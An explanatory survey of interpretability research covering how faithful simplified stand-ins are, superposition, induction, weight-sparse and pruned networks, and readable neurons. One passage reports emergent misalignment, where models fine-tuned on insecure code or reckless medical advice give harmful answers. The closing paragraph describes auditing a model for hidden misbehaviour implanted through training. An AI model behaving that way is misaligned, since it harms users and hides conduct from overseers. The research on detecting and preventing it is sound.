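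Rudin's worries about stand-ins apply to the last step of the procedure, because a stand-in that agrees with the network 90% of the time is still wrong in a tenth of cases and may be right in others for the wrong reasons. The cases it gets wrong may also include the ones that matter most. For example, if a bank's network refuses 10% of loan applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with the network 90% of the time but is wrong about every applicant the network refuses.

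A stand-in that only partly agrees with the bank's network can still be good enough to forecast how many of 10,000 applicants the network will approve. If it approves 500 people the network would refuse and refuses 500 the network would approve, its total is right, although it would mislead those 1,000 people about their own applications. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name suits this use. But even the forecast depends on whether the stand-in keeps agreeing with the network when next year's applicants differ from last year's.

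### Brackets in unfamiliar patterns

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified models still agree with the originals when the inputs change. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "( [ ]" the only correct closing bracket is ")". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

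The networks had two layers and were trained on 200,000 sequences. Friedman and colleagues scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. The networks made no mistakes on patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training, even with new types of bracket. They were almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

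They seemed to solve the task much as a hand-written algorithm does. The first layer works out the depth at each position, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. For every position, the second layer computes two lists of 32 numbers, called a query and a key. It multiplies the current position's query by each earlier position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The positions with the highest totals get most of the attention.

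Friedman and colleagues simplified this second attention step in three ways:

- They found the directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences, and discarded all the others.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made attention all-or-nothing, so that the highest-scoring position got all of it.

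With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering led to a similar gap. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough, and wrongly expected the original network to fail on new patterns that it handles well.

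All-or-nothing attention was misleading in the opposite direction. It closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On deeply nested sequences, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also gives too much to other brackets. The simplification removes that mistake, so someone who studied the simplified version would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

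The errors from cutting dimensions may arise because one of the strongest signals in the queries and keys is whether the depth is odd or even. A simplification that kept only that signal would be correct after "( [ ]", where the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is "(". After "( [ { } ]", the depth is again 1, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is "{", so the network would wrongly predict "}". The odd-even rule never fails when brackets nest at most two deep. The simplified networks kept more information than this, but they made the same type of error, tending to pick brackets an even number of levels too high or too low. The familiar patterns in the test were also short, with at most 30 brackets, so there were fewer chances for such errors.

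Choosing the dimensions from more varied sequences might narrow the gap. Friedman and colleagues doubt that this would always close the gap, because a feature can be essential for unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation between them. A method that keeps the largest variations will then discard that feature.

They also tested four-layer transformers trained on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character of code. Each layer had four attention heads, which are attention steps that run side by side, and the researchers simplified one head at a time by cutting its dimensions. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified version agreed with it consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005). Deeper nesting in the Java code made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other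 clues about which bracket comes next.

The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. That head seemed to perform induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

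The gap does not always appear. In a test with short commands such as "turn thrice", Friedman and colleagues found no gap when a verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences got longer. All their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time. But the comparison is well controlled, because only the test inputs changed. The complexity gap theorem guarantees that a simpler stand-in differs from the original somewhere, and in these experiments most of the differences were on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need predictions.

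### The same outputs by a different route

A stand-in can also match the outputs and get the steps wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very small example. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number x:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same units as the original. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra unit, absent from the original, that responded to that particular list. The penalty that keeps transcoders sparse caused this, because the original's method needs three active units for this list and the extra unit can replace all three.

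A unit of this type could compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to each of the first three outputs. For the input 1, 1, 1, it correctly returns 1, 1, 1. If the first input rises to 1.1, the original returns 1.1, 1, 1, but this unit returns 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. Olah therefore tried also penalizing the stand-in for responding differently from the original to small changes in the input. This removed the memorizing unit but left some other units slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real networks.

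A cross-layer transcoder is more flexible because its units can write to every later layer as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that such a transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. It uses a hand-built network with four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true.

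The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer units. Some of its first-layer units responded to whole combinations, such as "a and c but not b or d", and produced the final answer directly. The original network can't compute the answer with its second layer switched off, but anyone who read the transcoder would conclude that this layer does nothing.

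The training objective favors this shortcut. It penalizes active units, but the penalty rises little when a unit that is already active writes to more layers. Under one common penalty, a unit that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs twice the penalty of a unit that writes to one, whereas four separate units would incur four times the penalty. The preference for a simple description therefore caused the error, because the true description was longer than a false one that fitted equally well.

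The evidence from real language models is weaker. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. When a model completed a well-known software licence, the ordinary transcoders suggested a combination of general grammar and a little memorized text, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested memorization alone. Nobody has an independent account of how the model does this, so either explanation could be right. The result shows only that high agreement and few active units are not enough reason to trust a cross-layer transcoder, not that cross-layer transcoders are usually wrong.

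### A tiny network that kept the behaviour

Researchers can also train a separate, tiny network that they hope behaves like the large one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study why a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. They proposed that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph.

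Their network compresses n feature values, x, into a smaller number m and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants.

The smallest case stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network reads the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only the first is present, h = 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h = −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present, h = 0 and both readings are wrongly 0. If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, this method fails in 1% of cases, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 10%.

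Superposition depends on the max step. Without it, the readings would be h and −h, so the first feature alone would give 1 for itself and −1 for the second feature. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version never stores more features than it has dimensions. They also trained the nonlinear version to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Their network therefore kept superposition despite leaving out nearly everything else about a real network, but removing the max step as well would have eliminated it.

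Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometric patterns. Storing features is also different from computing with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can calculate absolute values for more features than it has units. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof that, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

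The best evidence that a finding from a toy network carries over to the original is a prediction that could have failed. A toy network may store only some of the extra features or all of them, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial and full representation. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out how the error should fall as the network gets wider. If the network stores only the most common features, the rate at which the error falls depends on how common the others are. If it stores all of them, the error should halve whenever the width doubles, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m.

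Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in them. The error fell with width roughly as the toy network predicted. This is much better evidence than a general resemblance, but it does not confirm every detail, because the toy network has no transformer layers and other theories also explain why larger models make smaller errors.

### Too small to show the behaviour

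Removing one layer can leave a network unable to do induction. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, induction predicts "Lovelace". Two attention layers can do this easily. The first copies to each position the word before it, so that the position of "Lovelace" also holds "Ada". The second finds the position that holds "Ada" as its previous word, and copies "Lovelace" from there. In a one-layer network, nothing at the position of "Lovelace" indicates that "Ada" came before it.

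*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer network needs a size at least proportional to the length n of the text to solve the task. Size here means h × m × p, where h is the number of attention heads, m is the length of the list at each position, and p is the number of bits in each entry. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling the length of the text adds only a fixed number of bits to each entry.

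The proof uses a text made of k pairs, each a marker followed by a 0 or a 1. One marker is a question mark, and the text ends with another question mark, so the network has to output the digit that followed the first one. In a single attention layer, each digit's contribution to the final position does not depend on the marker next to it, so the digits' combined contribution is the same wherever the first question mark is. Any of the k digits could be the right answer, so this combined contribution has to contain all of them, but it can hold only about h × m × p bits.

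Experiments agree with the theory. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could train two-layer networks on the task but had trouble training one-layer networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), two-layer networks reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. Accuracy was still 99.98% when the researchers removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept its contribution to the second layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the network has to match several preceding words instead of one.

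A one-layer network would therefore be a poor stand-in for studying induction in a language model, however well someone analysed it. It would also be a poor stand-in for the bracket experiments, since *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a similar limit for nested brackets. Tests on short texts may not reveal the problem, because the size a one-layer network needs grows with the length of the text, and a modest network might be large enough for a short text.

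The number of parameters can matter, as well as the number of layers. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Safety researchers want to study this in small models, which are cheaper to train and easier to examine.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, twice fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and another AI model rated the results. Only the two models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters became clearly more misaligned both times. Three others, including one with 30 billion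 parameters, did so once. The remaining seven, with up to 120 billion parameters, never did.

Training on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code made all 12 models misaligned, although larger models were affected more. An 8-billion-parameter model may therefore be a usable stand-in for research on medical advice but not for research on insecure code. The medical result still needs some caution, because many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training. A model could therefore score badly even if the behaviour it learned had not spread very far. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

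### Carrying a finding back to the original

Before applying a finding from a stand-in to the original, a researcher should compare the two on the kind of input the finding is about. Agreement on shallow sequences, for example, is not evidence for a claim about deep nesting. The researcher should report results for rare and common cases separately, and check that the stand-in matches the original clearly better than a trivial one such as "approve everyone". None of the test inputs should have been used to build the stand-in.

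To test a claim about the steps of a computation, researchers have to interfere with those steps. If an intermediate result matters in the stand-in, blocking that result in the original should change the output as the stand-in predicts. If the stand-in has no such step, as with the cross-layer transcoder, blocking the corresponding part of the original should make no difference. In the licence example, researchers suppressed units that the ordinary transcoders had linked to present-tense verbs, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same happened with a made-up licence. This suggests that general grammar plays a part, though altering a unit can also change an output that the unit does not normally control.

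Researchers who train a separate small network first need to check that it shows the same behaviour as the large one when trained and measured in the same way. They then need a prediction about the large network that would probably be false if the two worked differently, such as Liu and colleagues' prediction about error and width. Testing several sizes in between helps to show which parts of a finding depend on size.

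For example, in their work on preventing emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein trained models of different sizes on insecure code for 40 steps and saved copies along the way. In most of the runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early could prevent it with little loss of coding performance. This pattern held across sizes, but the right time to stop varied. A model with 30 billion parameters was still safe after 32 steps, while the one with 671 billion was safe only up to step 8, so a developer who chose the stopping point on the smaller model would have stopped the larger one far too late.

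## Neural networks trained or pruned to have few connections

Comparing a stand-in with the original network takes a lot of work, and the tests can still miss a difference. The comparison would be unnecessary if the original network were simple enough to read. One way to get closer to this is to make the network sparse, with most of its weights equal to zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so a reader has fewer connections to follow. But an answer may still depend on a large part of a sparse network, so researchers also look for the circuit behind each task and measure its size.

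### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Each unit in these networks reads only a few of the numbers in the list at its position, while a unit in an ordinary transformer reads all of them. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

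Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the network has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, the right continuation depends on whether an earlier line made a variable a set or a string.

To look for circuits, they divided each network into nodes and edges. A node is a single unit, or a single number that some step reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They used a training procedure to learn which nodes to turn off, rewarding good performance on the task and a small circuit. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text. They aimed for a loss of 0.15. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over cases, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds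 to a typical probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse network with a dense one that predicted code equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. When the researchers switched off a circuit and left the rest of the network on, performance on the task fell sharply.

They also found that a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. By description length, the larger network is less simple, because a description has to include the position of each nonzero weight. Specifying one position out of a million takes about 20 bits, and one out of a billion takes about 30. So enlarging the network without adding connections made it easier to interpret, even though its description became longer.

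### Closing a quotation mark and counting brackets

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. It works in two steps:

1. An early feedforward step computes two numbers at each position. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark. The second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention step uses the first number to find the opening mark, and copies the second number from there to the end of the text. A positive number makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

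Another circuit predicts how to close a Python list. Lists begin with "[" and end with "]", so a list inside another list may have to end with "]]". The network produces a signal at every "[", and an attention step averages this signal over the text so far. A second attention step predicts "]]" if the average is above a threshold.

This is an odd way to count, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets in 20 pieces of text give an average of 0.1, and the same two in 200 pieces give 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail to recognize a nested list if the list was very long, and it did fail when they tested the full network, not just the circuit. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched "[" in a comment before a simple list would raise the average and make the network close the list twice.

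These predictions are strong evidence for the account of the circuit because they concerned unusual inputs, where the simplified bracket networks that Friedman and colleagues studied were least reliable. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is weaker evidence that dense networks count the same way, because other counting methods could also fail on long lists.

The two circuits are not typical of everything in the network. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the short account of it leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult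 to find without already knowing which task to look for.

### What sparse training costs

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. They have had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way, although they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

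This is a much bigger sacrifice than people usually make for a simple model of tabular data, where the alternative may be only slightly more accurate. Sparse networks may still be useful for research, because a large dense network might compute something the same way a small sparse one does. But the sparse network is then a stand-in again, and somebody has to check it against the dense one.

Gao and colleagues tried to build that check into training. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each network's activity into the other's at every step. In the sparse network, they then changed the number that indicates the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar test on predicting whether a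 line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but this is the right kind of test because it changes the steps inside the dense network.

### Circuits that the full network does not use

In February 2026 a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published a replication using networks trained on simple English stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse networks needed fewer nodes than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse networks needed fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

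The researcher then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. In the real task, the network had to continue a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No network had learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so it was harder to find a circuit for the nonsense task. Still, if the search can produce a circuit for a task the network doesn't do, the circuits it finds are poor evidence of how the network does anything.

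Switching off nodes can create new behaviour because it changes what the remaining nodes do. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 5, so they cancel out. Switching off only the second raises the score by 5. A search over thousands of switches can use such effects to produce almost any result.

Rescaling also lets the search find smaller circuits. Before each step, a transformer rescales the list of numbers at each position to a standard size. With most nodes off, the numbers are smaller, so rescaling magnifies whatever is left. If the list shrinks to a tenth of its usual size, each remaining node's contribution counts ten times as much. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its values in the full network, the circuits became much larger.

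Several nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the full network. One responded to male names in the full network, but in the circuit it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full network. In one circuit, an attention step gave every word equal weight, although the same step concentrated on the name in the full network.

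The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. In the sentences used to search for small circuits, the two names always had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. When both names had the same gender, only the first rule worked. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it must mostly have been following the first rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits were accurate on the original sentences but gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they were following a rule that the network did not.

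The researcher attributed these failures to the search and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The replication also switched nodes off differently. Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their averages, but the replication set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures weaken the claim that sparse networks have smaller circuits, because that claim rests on the same kind of search. They don't show that the circuit for closing lists is wrong, especially since it correctly predicted mistakes in the full network.

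The researcher proposed finding a better measure of faithfulness, building it into the search, and then checking whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits. Another proposal is for each test to switch off a random selection of the nodes outside the circuit, or a selection chosen to make the circuit fail, instead of all of them at once. The circuit would then have to work whatever the other nodes were doing. A circuit that relied on two nodes cancelling out would fail when only one of them was off.

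### Removing weights from a finished network

Pruning a network after training takes much less computation than training a sparse one. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning also gives smaller circuits. The main network was a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with 83.7% accuracy. Zhang mostly used Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. After further training, the network's accuracy was within a few percentage points of the original with 70% of its weights removed, and about 20 points below the original with 90% removed.

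Zhang looked for circuits for 100 of the classes. The circuit for "American alligator" is a small set of nodes that can reproduce whether the network chooses that class. Zhang took three precautions, two of which address problems that the replication had found. The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. A limit on rescaling kept the network from magnifying the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared only circuits that agreed with their networks equally well, because a circuit can always be made smaller if it agrees with the network less well.

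These are averages for the original network and for two networks that Zhang pruned with Wanda and then trained further on the correct labels:

| | Original | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity score measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into separate groups than they would if their positions were shuffled at random. Pruning nearly quadrupled this score but did not make the circuits smaller. The typical circuit contained about 11,000 of the network's 74,160 nodes before pruning and about 600 more afterwards.

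Counting weights would have led to the opposite conclusion. After 70% of all weights are pruned, a circuit with 24.2% of the remaining weights has 7.3% of the original number, about a third of the 22.8% in the original circuits. After 90% are pruned, a circuit has about a ninth as many weights as the original circuits. But pruning removed weights everywhere, so even a random set of nodes would have lost about as many, and the decision about alligators still involves just as large a share of the network.

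Without the rescaling precaution, the circuits of the original network and of the network with 70% of its weights removed became far less faithful, while those of the most heavily pruned network hardly changed. Omitting the precaution could therefore have made pruned circuits look smaller only because of how the search worked.

A pruned network has also been trained for longer than the original, which could change it even without pruning. Zhang therefore gave a copy of the original the same further training without removing any weights. One test scored how well important units distinguish one class from the others. The original network scored 0.853, the unpruned copy scored 0.773, and the network with 70% of its weights removed scored 0.791. Further training explains the whole drop from the original's score, and pruning seems to have reversed a little of it.

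Pruned networks are fragile, which may explain why their circuits were slightly larger. When Zhang fixed a random tenth of the nodes at their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. A fragile network may need a larger circuit to withstand the test, so the safer conclusion is that pruning did not make the circuits smaller.

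Zhang also checked that the circuits contained what each class depends on. Pruning without further training cut the network's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights that were in the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across the 100 classes, such repairs undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning, measured by the probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. A circuit that produced the right answers in a different way from the network would probably have failed this test.

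Zhang suggests that pruning and sparse training differ because a network that is sparse during training can organize its computation around the shortage of connections, while pruning removes connections from a computation organized without regard to sparsity. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training Zhang's network with sparse weights. Closing a quotation mark is also a far simpler task than recognizing an alligator, which might explain some of the difference. Gao and colleagues measured circuits in edges, which are weights, so some of their 16-fold difference might come from having fewer weights everywhere. The replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, but it used the search that also solved the nonsense task.

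### One weight at a time

Most of these problems come from searching for a circuit, and testing weights individually avoids that search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and looked for the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most. They then asked a language model to describe those places with a short rule, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

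To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75% of the accuracy lost by removing the weight. Switching the weight on only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%. A rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, and it had to keep working on ten new pieces of text. For the weight with the rule about "import" and "from", the two tests recovered 100% and 0% of the lost accuracy.

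In a sparse network from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between two networks with the same design, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse one 9.6% passed, and in the dense one 1.5% did. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% passed. Weights with a large effect passed more often, including about a quarter of those in the sparse networks. One unit that responded to numbers had nine nonzero inputs, and the language model found separate rules for them, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits.

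These results support sparse training more directly than circuit sizes do, because the test leaves the rest of the network on and doesn't search for a combination of nodes that works. But most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse networks. Some may have failed because the rules could refer only to nearby words, and so could not express an idea such as "inside a quotation". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

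### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

Another approach keeps the existing network but rewrites its weights. Suppose a step has four inputs and four outputs, and all 16 weights between them are 1. Every output is then the sum of the inputs. One extra unit in the middle can add the inputs and pass the sum to each output, which gives exactly the same result with eight connections instead of 16.

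Real weights are rarely so regular, so Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate them. They replace a table of weights with two sparse tables, one leading into a set of middle units and one leading out, and fit them so that the outputs stay close to the original table's on sample text. They tried this on single tables in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their method produced circuits with fewer connections than transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well, and it used less than 1% as much data.

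Yan and colleagues also compared their method with two exact ways of splitting a table that don't give sparse results. These needed more connections, so they conclude that sparsity, and not splitting alone, makes the circuits small. Given Zhang's results, this is not very convincing. In the exact versions, nearly every middle unit connects to every input and output, so they were almost bound to have more connections. The sparse circuits also contained fewer units than the transcoders' circuits, which is better evidence.

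Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 tables in the main layers of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, leaving 27 million nonzero weights. At first the errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a network they had trained to be equally sparse from the start. The rewritten network needed less than 1% as much text. On two of four tasks, the two networks' circuits were similar in quality. On the other two, switching off the circuits they found did almost no harm to the network trained from the start, but it did harm the rewritten network.

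So an existing network can get small circuits without sparse training, provided it also gets new units. This fits Zhang's finding, since pruning keeps the original units. But both of Yan and colleagues' networks kept about a third of their weights, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about extreme sparsity. Retraining also changes GPT-2 slightly, so the rewritten network may reach its predictions differently from the original.

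### Whether dense networks need simplifying

All this work assumes that ordinary dense networks are too tangled to interpret. The main reason for this assumption was that single neurons, the units inside feedforward layers, each seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers often attributed to superposition. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought.

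Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They used Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model. Earlier researchers had measured the outputs of each feedforward step, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a few active features, give circuits with about as few units.

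Two hundred neurons are a small part of a model with more than 450,000. But Arora and colleagues also tested circuits by fixing all the other neurons at their average values, so effects that cancel out may have made their circuits look smaller too. Their method is probably less vulnerable to this, because it ranks neurons by importance instead of searching for a combination that works. A circuit with few neurons can also still have many connections. Each neuron in this model has about 12,000 weights, so 200 of them have about 2.5 million, compared with nine weights in the circuit for closing quotation marks.

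In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued that the early evidence for tangled neurons was misleading. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from neurons extending what they respond to. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

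Cammarata also went back to an early image network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He added newer techniques for helping deep networks learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If he is right, the network became readable because it learned better, not because anyone made it simpler. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how much weak activity is included.

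It may be better to look at what a neuron adds to a model's output than at what it responds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, takes this approach. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

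A reader may therefore understand each neuron and still have too many to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They present this as evidence that dense networks are already sparse in practice. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number is a better measure than the share of how much a person would have to read, and by that measure larger models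 are much more complex.

These findings are consistent with the tests of single weights, in which dense networks did very badly, because a neuron can have a clear role even if none of its thousands of incoming weights has one. Sparse training may therefore matter less for finding out what a neuron represents than for finding out how the network computes it. Tigges and colleagues study this computation by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron, and find that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates.

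It is less clear whether descriptions of neurons remain accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Given a description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire papers, notes that this kind of research began as a way to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may not cover those situations.

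Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden misbehaviour that researchers had added to a model through further training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons did not require simplifying the models first or training stand-ins for them.
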